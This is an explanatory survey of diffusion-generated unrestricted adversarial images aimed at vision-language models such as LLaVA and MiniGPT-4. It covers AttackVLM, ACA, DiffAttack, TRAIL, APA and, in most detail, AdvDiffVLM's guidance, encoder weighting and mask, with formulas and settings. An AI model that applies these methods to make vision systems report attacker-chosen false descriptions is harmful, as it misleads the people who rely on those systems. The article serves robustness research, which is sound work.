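# Diffusion-generated unrestricted adversarial images against vision-language models

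## What is an unrestricted adversarial image, and why use a diffusion model to make one?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it while people still see what it shows. Researchers first described such pictures for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. More recent work covers vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text together and answer in text, so an attacker can aim for a whole false description. In one example from *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an open VLM correctly described a photograph of an antique car on grass, then described the altered version as a woman on a bench blowing bubbles.

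Most adversarial images are ordinary photographs with a thin layer of added noise, whose strength the attacker limits in advance. Guo and colleagues' method, AdvDiffVLM, instead has a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many text-to-image tools, regenerate the photograph while steering the process toward a false description. The method sets no limit on how much any pixel may change, so the resulting pictures are called unrestricted adversarial images.

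### How a picture reaches the language model

A VLM's image encoder, which is a neural network, first turns the picture into a long list of numbers called features. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two widely tested open VLMs, a simple projection layer then converts these features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model generates its answer from the converted features and the user's question, not from the raw pixels. An attacker who shifts the features can therefore change the answer, even if the picture looks almost the same.

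Many attacks start from CLIP, a pair of public encoders, one for images and one for text. Training on 400 million image-text pairs makes the encoders place an image and a fitting caption close together in a shared feature space. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP and similar encoders in an attack known as AttackVLM, the starting point for most later work. They assumed an attacker who wants one particular answer and cannot look inside the model under attack, the victim. Such an attacker can still compute gradients on an open model, the surrogate, build the image there and then try it on the victim. Success on the victim is called transfer. With $x$ for the source image,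 $x_{\text{tar}}$ for a target image showing what the victim should report, and $\phi$ for the surrogate's image encoder, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\ \phi(x_{\text{adv}})^{\top}\phi(x_{\text{tar}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_{\text{adv}}-x\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

Zhao and colleagues drew target captions at random from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and illustrated each one with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They then changed the source image in 100 small steps. Each step raised the similarity to the target and brought any pixel that had passed the limit $\epsilon$ back within it.

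Matching the picture directly to the target sentence with CLIP's text encoder worked less well than matching it to Stable Diffusion's illustration of the sentence. On one CLIP surrogate, text matching raised the similarity between image and sentence to 0.570, compared with 0.302 for image matching and 0.313 for the illustrations themselves. But when MiniGPT-4 described the pictures, its answers were closer to the target sentence after image matching (0.522) than after text matching (0.443). Untouched photographs scored 0.417. Zhao and colleagues suspected that text matching overfits to quirks of one surrogate that other models do not share.

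Transfer was also very uneven. Image matching raised the score from 0.402 to 0.700 on UniDiffuser but only from 0.388 to 0.400 on LLaVA. UniDiffuser contains one of the public CLIP image encoders, which probably explains much of the gap, and Guo and colleagues therefore count it as a partly known victim. Zhao and colleagues raised the LLaVA score to 0.542, but only by querying the model repeatedly while they refined the image, which a pure transfer attack does not do.

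### The norm bound and what 16/255 means

The condition after "subject to" is the norm bound. The usual choice is the infinity norm, which takes the largest change anywhere in the picture:

$$\|x_{\text{adv}}-x\|_\infty=\max_i\,|x_{\text{adv},i}-x_i|\le\epsilon .$$

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. Under a bound of 16/255, an attack can raise or lower each value by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the full range, as long as the result stays between 0 and 255. It can change every value at once, which means 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8 levels, and Guo and colleagues allowed 16 for the norm-bounded attacks in their comparison.

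*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the choice to measure the largest change to work by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. They reasoned that digital devices round brightness values and so ignore changes below a certain size. That argument covers only changes smaller than one brightness level, so it doesn't justify a bound of 16.

A norm bound can exclude changes that don't affect what people see in an image, and allow changes that do. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) pointed to small photographs of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. People see the same animal, yet the largest change to a pixel value is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly fourteen times what 16/255 allows. Sharif and colleagues also altered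 about 4% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, choosing the alterations to mislead people. This is a small change under a norm that counts altered pixels, but participants named the digit correctly only about 3% of the time.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on ordinary-sized photographs. Its 42 participants strengthened a change step by step and stopped when they just noticed it. On a photograph of a cat, the median stopping point was 35 levels for a block of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 levels for a block of 101 by 101. A bound of 16 therefore forbids a small patch that most participants would have missed, while allowing a large one that most had already noticed. Location also mattered. Participants stopped at 62 levels when the change affected 288 red values scattered at random, but at 37 when it affected 288 red values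 around the cat's eyes. Every p-norm gives those two patterns the same size at the same strength, so no choice of $p$ fixes this mismatch. The study used only three photographs, and participants started from the clean version, which someone who meets a finished adversarial image usually cannot see.

The norm bound is useful because a computer can check it quickly, and because two attacks under the same bound are allowed the same maximum change to an image. Without the bound, a person has to check the images by eye.

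### What "unrestricted" means

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) gave the broadest definition in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that looks realistic to people but that the model labels differently than people would. It doesn't have to be made from an existing image, and every norm-bounded adversarial image is a special case.

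Song and colleagues made their unrestricted adversarial images from scratch with a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, searching its inputs for pictures that a classifier got wrong. Five crowd workers labelled each picture, and the majority decided what it showed. One test used a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a bound of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on more than 5.8% of digits. The generated digits were all chosen because the classifier misread them, and 88.8% still looked to people like the intended digit. As Song and colleagues pointed out, the guarantee did not cover such pictures, so these results did not break it.

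In the same year, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on the same principle. Defenders would submit a model that tells birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure, and attackers could submit any picture. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously a bird (or a bicycle) and the model confidently gave the other answer. Under a norm bound, the altered image is assumed to keep the source image's label. The contest had no source image, so the judges had to supply the label.

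Later authors have used the word in narrower senses, and they do not agree on how visible a change may be. The organisers of a 2021 contest, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), had in mind large and visible modifications that leave a person's reading of the picture intact. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such pictures on people, are much stricter. They start from a source image $x$ that the model labels correctly and an edit that no pixel norm limits. The edited image $x'$ must then meet three conditions:

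- **Meaning preserved.** The label most people give to $x'$ is the label most people give to $x$.
- **Attack success.** The model gives $x'$ some other label.
- **Perceived modification within a tolerance.** People rate how modified a picture seems, and the average ratings of edited and original pictures differ by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$, or $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]|\le\Delta$.

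Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ at 0.2 in their human study, where three diffusion-based attacks on classifiers failed the third condition. The standard is the collection the originals came from, so an edited copy of a grainy old photograph may stay grainy. Attacks that limit changes inside a generator's compressed representation still count as unrestricted, because they don't directly limit changes to the pixels. The definition excludes pictures made from scratch, including the digits of Song and colleagues.

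The three conditions assume a classifier and a single correct label, so they have to be adapted slightly for a targeted attack on a VLM. People should still describe the edited picture as they would the source image, and the victim's answer must match the target, not merely be wrong. The term "unrestricted" can also cover pictures of quite different quality in different papers. A picture with an obvious colour cast that everyone still recognises would pass under the 2021 contest's description but could fail under that of Fazlija and colleagues.

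### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later systems build. During training, a fixed procedure mixes random noise into a real picture $x_0$ over $T=1000$ steps. The noisy picture at any step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

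where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. With the schedule Ho and colleagues used, the picture has a weight of about 0.81 and the noise 0.58 at step 200. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1000 practically nothing of the picture remains.

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards, each time subtracting part of the predicted noise:

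$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the single-step counterpart of $\bar\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a little fresh noise, which some samplers leave out. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes generation as running from coarse structure to fine detail. Attacks on VLMs usually start partway through this process, from a source image with some noise added, so that much of the original layout survives.

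Steering depends on a quantity called the score. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture, that is, the direction in which to change the pixels so that the picture becomes more typical of the training data at that noise level. The predicted noise supplies it directly:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The minus sign makes sense, since a noisy picture becomes more typical as the noise leaves it.

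Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the score to make a diffusion model produce a chosen class $y$, say a corgi. By Bayes' rule, the score of "a typical picture that is also a corgi" equals the ordinary score plus the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for "corgi". Rewritten in terms of predicted noise, with a factor $s$ for strength, this is the standard guidance formula:

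$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

The gradient has a minus sign because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise from the image. Subtracting the gradient from the noise therefore adds the gradient to the image, which moves the image toward $y$.

AdvDiffVLM turns guidance into an attack by replacing $\log p(y\mid x_t)$ with the similarity between the current picture and the target image on a surrogate encoder, the quantity that AttackVLM maximises. Before anyone used guidance to attack VLMs, Ho and Salimans (2022) observed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance can be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier.

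Dhariwal and Nichol saw a similar mismatch. At a guidance scale of $s=1$, their classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but the pictures did not look like that class to a person. Raising the scale to $s=10$ produced recognisable corgis that the classifier also labelled correctly, but an attacker wants the mismatch. Their classifiers were also trained on noisy pictures, which Ho and Salimans treat as a requirement of the method. A CLIP surrogate is pretrained on ordinary pictures, so its gradient on a half-noisy picture is a rougher guide.

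### Why attackers turn to diffusion

Guo and colleagues give two main reasons for switching to a diffusion model. The first is that it steers the attack toward natural-looking pictures. A norm-bounded attack is constrained only by the source image and the cap on how much it can change, and within that cap a plausible texture is no more likely than static. In a diffusion model, every denoising step moves the picture toward what the training photographs look like, so the attack signal has to be compatible with these repeated corrections. The second reason is that they expected this extra information about natural pictures to speed up the search, because the norm-bounded attacks they tried needed hundreds of small iterations.

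The other reason is that changes with a natural-looking trace of the target's content may transfer better to other models. Guo and colleagues argue this, and blame poor transfer on unnatural noise. When Zhao and colleagues magnified their adversarial noise tenfold and ran a captioning model on it, neither the noise nor the captions contained anything of the target. The hypothesis is plausible, since encoders with different quirks should still respond alike to a recognisable shape, but it needs to be tested on victims that share no encoder with the surrogates.

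Both reasons have a drawback. A diffusion model tends to produce pictures that are typical in general rather than faithful to a particular source image, so it can replace a face or a shop sign with another that looks just as natural. And the more clearly a change expresses the target's meaning, the more likely people are to see that meaning too. If guidance adds a visible skateboarder to a street scene, a VLM that reports a skateboarder is correct.

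## Where in the generation process can the attack signal be inserted?

An attacker can insert the signal into a diffusion model's starting noise, the partly denoised image at each step, the model's weights, or the text prompt. Researchers have tried all four, mostly against image classifiers. In that setting, the surrogate is another classifier, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images that the victim mislabels, usually with any wrong label counting as a success. Some researchers later tried the same attacks on VLMs, with much weaker results.

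Most of these attacks run on Stable Diffusion. Its encoder compresses the image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0$. The model adds and removes noise in the latent rather than in the pixels, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into an image.

### The starting latent

An attacker who wants to alter one particular photograph needs the noise from which the model would regenerate it. Finding that noise is known as inversion. The usual technique, DDIM inversion, takes its name from a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Each DDIM step estimates the clean latent, then mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level:

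$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t).$$

Inversion applies the same rule in the other direction, with slightly more noise each time:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t).$$

The inversion is only approximate. Undoing the step from $t+1$ to $t$ exactly requires the network's prediction at $z_{t+1}$, but $z_{t+1}$ is what the inversion computes, so it uses the prediction at $z_t$ instead. The two predictions are nearly equal when the steps are small, but the errors add up. Captions make this worse. By default, Stable Diffusion takes 7.5 times the noise it predicts with the caption and subtracts 6.5 times the noise it predicts with an empty one. This makes the picture follow the caption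 more closely, but it also amplifies small errors, and the regenerated picture can drift visibly from the photograph.

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds its Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) on inversion, with a repair borrowed from image editing. ACA inverts the photograph without the amplification and records the latent at every step. It then regenerates the photograph with the amplification on, adjusting the numerical code of the empty caption at each step until the result returns to the recorded path. The repair works well, since ten classifiers mislabelled an average of 7.4% of the regenerated pictures, compared with 6.8% of the originals.

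The attack itself is a small change $\delta$ to the starting latent $z_T$. If $\bar z_0(\delta)$ is the finished latent that grows out of $z_T+\delta$, $F$ is the surrogate classifier (with the decoder in front of it) and $y$ is the true label, ACA looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(F(\bar z_0(\delta)),y\big)-\beta\,\|\bar z_0(\delta)-z_0\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa .$$

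The first term, the cross-entropy, grows as the surrogate becomes less confident in the true label. The second term keeps the result near the source. A cap with $\kappa=0.1$ applies to the starting latent, but it puts no fixed limit on any pixel.

Computing the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the starting noise would require backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps, which takes more memory than the graphics card has. ACA therefore treats the effect of the whole chain as a constant, about 14.6. The constant makes no difference, because ACA normalises each gradient and then uses only its sign. In effect, ACA takes the direction that would raise the loss on the finished latent and applies it unchanged to the starting noise.

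This approach is crude, but it worked on classifiers. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, ACA's images fooled nine other classifiers 58.7% of the time on average, against 36.2% for the best earlier unrestricted attack in the comparison. Each image took about two minutes to generate. ACA sometimes changed the subject of the photograph. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the automatic captions, which don't always describe the picture well.

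*DiffAttack* leaves the model less room to drift. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, invert the photograph for only 5 of 20 steps and optimise the partly noisy latent they reach. Because generation runs from coarse to fine, stopping short leaves the layout mostly in place. Two further terms in the loss use the network's attention maps, which record how strongly its parts influence one another:

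- **Self-attention** links regions of the picture to each other and reflects its structure. DiffAttack penalises any difference between these maps and those of an unattacked copy.
- **Cross-attention** links regions of the picture to words in the caption. DiffAttack spreads this attention evenly, so that the word "cat" no longer points at the cat. The idea is that a change which confuses the diffusion model's own sense of the object should also confuse other models.

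The ablations, which removed one component at a time, suggest that inversion depth matters far more than the attention terms. The researchers measured image quality with FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, so lower is better. Unaltered photographs scored 57.8. Attacked images scored 97.9 after ten inversion steps, 66.7 after five, and 63.5 once the self-attention term was added. The cross-attention term helped transfer only slightly, lowering the average accuracy of the other classifiers from 66.5% to 65.4%. Changing only the main object, which people might notice less, improved FID, but the other classifiers' accuracy rose to 73% or more, probably because they also use the background.

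### Every denoising step

An attacker can alter the partly denoised image at each step instead of only choosing the starting noise. AdvDiff does this with the guidance formula of Dhariwal and Nichol, but steers toward a wrong label. In *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao apply the formula to a noise prediction that already steers toward the true class, such as "tractor", so the two directions conflict at every step. After generating an image, AdvDiff also uses the surrogate's gradient on that image to adjust the starting noise, then generates again.

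AdvDiff starts from random noise, so there is no source image to stay close to, and only the class label keeps the generated object in its intended class. Strong guidance degrades the image, and the failure cases that Dai and colleagues show have noisy textures. The attack also transfers poorly to other models, because a gradient toward one chosen wrong label depends on the particular surrogate model's decision boundaries. Guiding away from the true label improved transfer but reduced image quality.

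Dai and colleagues point out that denoising also weakens the attack, because the model tends to remove an injected gradient as if it were ordinary noise. Methods that inject a gradient directly therefore have to make it larger, which lowers image quality. They include AdvDiffuser, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), among these methods. AdvDiffuser applies projected gradient steps during sampling, moving the partly denoised image a short way along the classifier's gradient and clipping the move to a limit. A saliency mask marks the regions the classifier relies on most and protects the subject, so the changes fall mainly elsewhere. Dai and colleagues, who developed a competing method, chose a picture of a mushroom to compare methods, and in this single example AdvDiffuser had clearly altered the texture.

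A further difficulty is that the surrogate is designed for finished pictures but gets a noisy one. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called InSUR, which keeps the text prompt fixed, such as a request for a realistic image of a canoe, and changes the latent. At each step, InSUR first makes up to four long DDIM jumps to get a rough version of the finished picture. It computes the attack gradient on this rough version, uses it to adjust the current latent, and then takes the ordinary small step. In one test with a vision transformer as surrogate, adding the rough version raised the average ASR from 43.3% to 60.1% and the time per picture from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

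InSUR keeps the image on subject by denoising twice from the same point, with and without the attack, and capping the distance between the two results. If a classifier labels the unattacked image correctly and the attacked one wrongly, the attack probably caused the error. Some of the changes look quite natural, such as fog around a castle or different light on a jellyfish. But the unattacked image is also generated, so the cap doesn't limit the distance from a real photograph. To start from a real photograph, an attacker would need to invert it first.

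### The model's own weights

ACA and DiffAttack leave the diffusion model as it is. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, argue that this limits them, because the model has learned to produce natural pictures, whereas the attacker wants pictures that are natural and also carry features of some other class. TRAIL therefore retrains the noise-predicting network for every single photograph. Over 100 updates it minimises

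$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(\mathrm{DM}(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dis}\big(\mathrm{DM}(x),x\big),$$

where $\mathrm{DM}(x)$ is the picture the model makes from $x$, the first loss is low when the surrogate misreads that picture, and the second measures its pixel distance from the source. To save memory, each update jumps from a randomly chosen step straight to an estimate of the finished picture and sends the gradient back through that jump alone. TRAIL then adds noise to the photograph for 8 of 80 steps and denoises it with the altered network, adding guidance from the surrogate at each step.

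The number of noising steps affects both attack success and image quality. Xue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the original and regenerated latents that grows with the noise level. In their tests, more noising steps raised the attack success rate but made the images less similar to the source and visibly worse. At the setting they chose, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate classifier, TRAIL fooled other classifiers 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack and 63.3% for ACA.

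APA also changes the weights, but it does so to preserve the photograph and inserts the attack elsewhere. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that the easiest way to fool a classifier is to ruin the picture. An optimiser that pursues attack and similarity together tends to do this, so they split the optimisation into two stages.

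APA first trains a LoRA, a small add-on to the network, on the source photograph alone. The LoRA learns to predict the noise in noisy versions of that photograph, so the model can regenerate something close to it even from a disturbed starting latent. In the second stage, APA inverts the photograph and optimises the latent against a surrogate, much as ACA does, but with a cap of 0.4 instead of 0.1. Guidance in the final denoising steps adds to the effect. For this guidance, APA feeds the surrogate a blend of the estimated finished picture and the original, which is cleaner than the half-noisy latent.

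With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same gradient shortcut, APA reached an attack success rate of 75.3% on other classifiers, compared with 59.5% for ACA. APA's images were also closer to the source images, scoring 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images, compared with 0.37 for ACA. When Jiang and colleagues computed the real gradient through the whole denoising chain, APA's success rate rose to 88.0%. This suggests that the shortcut lowers the success rate substantially, but the run with the real gradient also used 10 denoising steps instead of 50, so the gradient may not explain the whole increase.

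### The text

Text can enter the attack either as actual words or as an embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts a prompt. Editing the embedding is attractive because the diffusion model then does all the drawing, but in the DiffAttack paper's test it transferred less well to other classifiers than the latent attack did. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the paper replaced the name of the true class with that of the classifier's second guess and optimised the new embedding. The surrogate's accuracy was 13.4%, compared with 13.9% under the latent attack, but the other classifiers still got 80.1% right, compared with 65.4%. The paper's explanation is that text controls the general content of a picture and has little effect on local detail.

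Jiang and colleagues found much the same when they ran APA on the prompt embedding. The attack success rate on other classifiers fell from 88.0% to 62.1%, while the LPIPS distance from the source image fell from 0.23 to 0.09. In both experiments, editing the embedding kept the image closer to the original, but the attack transferred less well.

An attack can also search over the real words of the prompt. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, fill in a template sentence about an animal with words for its number, colour, appearance, gesture, background and weather. They send the sentence to Midjourney, a commercial image generator whose internals they cannot see, and record how often a classifier mislabels the resulting images. A genetic algorithm keeps the more successful sentences, swaps words between them and occasionally changes a word at random.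 After at most eight rounds, a ten-animal classifier mislabelled 85.7% of the images, compared with 29.3% when the words were chosen at random and 1.0% when the prompt simply asked for the animal.

The winning sentences often contained "foggy", "stretching" or "wearing clothes". Zhu and colleagues also searched Google for real photographs that fit such descriptions, and the classifier misread 42% of them, compared with 14% for random descriptions. The attack therefore finds ordinary scenes that the classifier handles badly, but it cannot alter a given photograph or target a chosen answer.

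The search could also remove the animal altogether. To prevent this, the score that ranks the sentences includes the CLIP similarity between the picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Ten volunteers rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal, and the average was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it. This safeguard would be hard to reuse in an attack on a VLM, because such attacks usually try to move the picture's CLIP features away from its real subject, and the safeguard favors pictures whose features stay close to it.

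### What happened on vision-language models

Xue and colleagues tested TRAIL, ACA and DiffAttack on a large CLIP model, which had to choose among 1,000 labels, and on LLaVA-1.5, a VLM, which had to say whether each picture belonged to its correct category. The attacks used only small classifiers as surrogates. The table shows how often each model was wrong when the surrogate was ResNet-50. It also includes Natural Color Fool, an older attack that only changes colours, for comparison.

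| Pictures | CLIP wrong | LLaVA-1.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30.6% | 6.9% |
| Natural Color Fool | 38.1% | 7.6% |
| DiffAttack | 55.9% | 15.6% |
| ACA | 56.3% | 22.0% |
| TRAIL | 70.4% | 25.1% |

The diffusion-based attacks had some effect on LLaVA-1.5, while recolouring had almost none. But even TRAIL raised the error rate only about 18 percentage points above the rate on unaltered pictures, and Xue and colleagues call the effect limited. The two columns are not directly comparable, because confusing similar categories counts as an error when choosing among 1,000 labels but not when answering a yes-or-no question. The test also does not show how LLaVA-1.5 would have described the pictures.

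Hu and colleagues gave InSUR a better starting point by using a small CLIP model as the surrogate. They asked each VLM what was in the picture and offered four answers: police car, ambulance, taxi and school bus. InSUR fooled the surrogate on 97.5% of the pictures, but LLaVA-1.5 on only 22.2% and Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open VLM, on 35.1%. Without the preview of the finished picture, it fooled the two VLMs on 11.1% and 16.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test on about 40 pictures, of which the VLMs identified 36 or 37 correctly without the attack, so 22.2% would mean eight pictures. The preview seems to help on VLMs as well, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

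Jiang and colleagues also extended APA to visual question answering. Even so, this family of attacks is mostly designed to make a model miss the right answer, and making a VLM give a particular false description requires more. DiffAttack transferred poorly when aimed at a chosen wrong label, as did every other attack in the comparison. AdvDiffVLM also intervenes at the denoising steps, but it guides the attack toward a target image.

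## How does AdvDiffVLM steer a picture toward a target description?

AdvDiffVLM starts from a photograph and a target caption. It adds some noise to the photograph, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. At every denoising step, it pulls the picture's CLIP features toward those of an illustration of the caption. *Efficiently Adversarial Examples Generation for Visual-Language Models under Targeted Transfer Scenarios* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, gives an example with a photograph of a panda and a target caption about a little girl taking tennis lessons. BLIP, an open captioning model, described the finished picture as a little girl playing with a teddy bear and a tennis ball. The girl and the ball come from the target, and the teddy bear probably comes from the panda.

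### Preparing the two pictures

The attacker first turns the target caption into a target image, as in AttackVLM. Guo and colleagues did this for 1,000 MS-COCO captions. Their source images came from the 2017 NeurIPS adversarial competition, whose photographs have ImageNet labels.

The attacker then adds noise to the source image, but only part of the way. The setting $t^*=0.2$ means 40 of the sampler's 200 steps, which corresponds to step 200 of 1,000 on the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues. At that depth the picture is still stronger than the noise, so the diffusion model mainly redraws texture and fine detail.

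AdvDiffVLM draws its noise at random instead of using inversion, so the output would differ somewhat from the source even if the attacker added no attack signal.

### One denoising step

Write $\tilde x_t$ for the partly denoised picture at step $t$, $x_{\text{tar}}$ for the target image and $\phi_i$ for the $i$-th of four CLIP image encoders. The attack computes the gradient of the weighted similarity to the target,

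$$g=\nabla_{\tilde x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\cos\big(\phi_i(\tilde x_t),\phi_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big),$$

and clips every entry of $g$ to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, with $\delta=0.0025$. It then combines the clipped gradient with the diffusion model's noise prediction, scaled by a strength $s=35$. In the standard form of guidance, the sampler would use

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g .$$

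These settings make each push small, so the target's features build up gradually over many steps. The product $s\delta$ is 0.0875, so at the noisiest step, where $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.58, the gradient can shift each value of the predicted noise by at most about 0.05. Noise values typically have a size of about 1.

The clip limits the gradient but doesn't cap the difference between the finished picture and the source photograph. Guo and colleagues start from an optimisation problem that does cap this difference, $D(x,x_{\text{adv}})\le\epsilon$, but no step of their algorithm measures it. Only the shallow noising, the clip and the mask described below keep the picture close to the source, and none of them guarantees a maximum distance.

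### Weighting the four encoders

The four surrogates are CLIP encoders with different architectures: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32). A simple sum of their similarities can favour whichever encoder is easiest to satisfy on a given photograph. AdvDiffVLM therefore gives each encoder a weight that depends on its recent progress. With $L_i(t)$ for the similarity on encoder $i$ at step $t$ and $N_m$ for the number of encoders, the weight is

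$$w_i(t)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N_m}\exp\big(\tau\,L_j(t+1)/L_j(t+2)\big)}{N_m\,\exp\big(\tau\,L_i(t+1)/L_i(t+2)\big)} .$$

Step numbers decrease during denoising, so step $t+2$ comes before step $t+1$, and the ratio measures how much the similarity just grew. An encoder whose similarity grew quickly has a large denominator and gets a small weight. The formula needs two earlier values, so all weights equal 1 for the first two steps.

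Take two encoders with invented numbers. On encoder A the similarity has just risen from 0.20 to 0.24, a ratio of 1.2. On encoder B it has risen from 0.20 to 0.21, a ratio of 1.05. With the paper's setting $\tau=2$, the exponentials are $e^{2.4}\approx 11.02$ and $e^{2.1}\approx 8.17$, which gives

$$w_A=\frac{11.02+8.17}{2\times 11.02}\approx 0.87,\qquad w_B=\frac{11.02+8.17}{2\times 8.17}\approx 1.17 .$$

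The next gradient therefore counts encoder B, which is lagging, about a third more heavily than encoder A.

Guo and colleagues describe $\tau$ as a temperature and write that a larger value brings all the weights close to 1, but their formula has the opposite effect. With $\tau=10$, the same ratios give weights of 0.61 and 2.74. Their description would fit a formula that divides by $\tau$, as is usual for a temperature. With that formula, $\tau=2$ would give weights of 0.96 and 1.04, which is almost an unweighted sum. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method has to find out which version the experiments used.

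### The random mask

Guidance alone tends to concentrate the target's features in one part of the picture, where people can see them. To spread them out, AdvDiffVLM restores small pieces of the source image at every step.

It chooses the pieces with Grad-CAM, a technique that marks which regions of a picture a classifier relied on for its label. Guo and colleagues clip the values of this saliency map to between 0.3 and 0.7 and turn them into probabilities. They draw one location at random and mark the 8 by 8 square around it with ones in a mask $m$ that is zero elsewhere. The method then blends a freshly noised copy of the source, $x_t$, into the attacked picture:

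$$\hat x_t=m\odot x_t+(1-m)\odot\tilde x_t ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Inside the square, the picture goes back to the source at the current noise level. Outside it, the attacked picture stays.

Salient regions are more likely to be restored to the original, so the photograph's subject should change less than its background. Clipping keeps this preference mild, making the most salient location at most 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as the least salient one. Guo and colleagues chose a mild preference because, they argue, AdvDiffuser's mask protects the subject throughout and so leaves too little of the picture to change for an attack on a VLM. Replacing Grad-CAM with three related techniques changed their scores by no more than 0.001, which makes sense if clipping removes most of the differences between the maps.

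The text and the pseudocode differ on whether the blend $\hat x_t$ is used to predict noise. In the text, the diffusion model predicts noise from $\hat x_t$. In the pseudocode, the method computes $\hat x_t$ but then predicts noise from $\tilde x_t$, so the mask would have no effect. The mask does have an effect in the ablations, so the experiments presumably followed the text.

### Ten passes

One pass through the denoising steps embeds only part of the target. Guo and colleagues therefore use the finished picture as a new source, add noise to it and denoise it again, for ten passes in all. (The pseudocode includes the outer loop but omits the step that adds fresh noise.) Transfer improved with each extra pass, but the gains became small after six passes on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 (another open VLM), eight on Img2LLM (also an open VLM) and ten on LLaVA.

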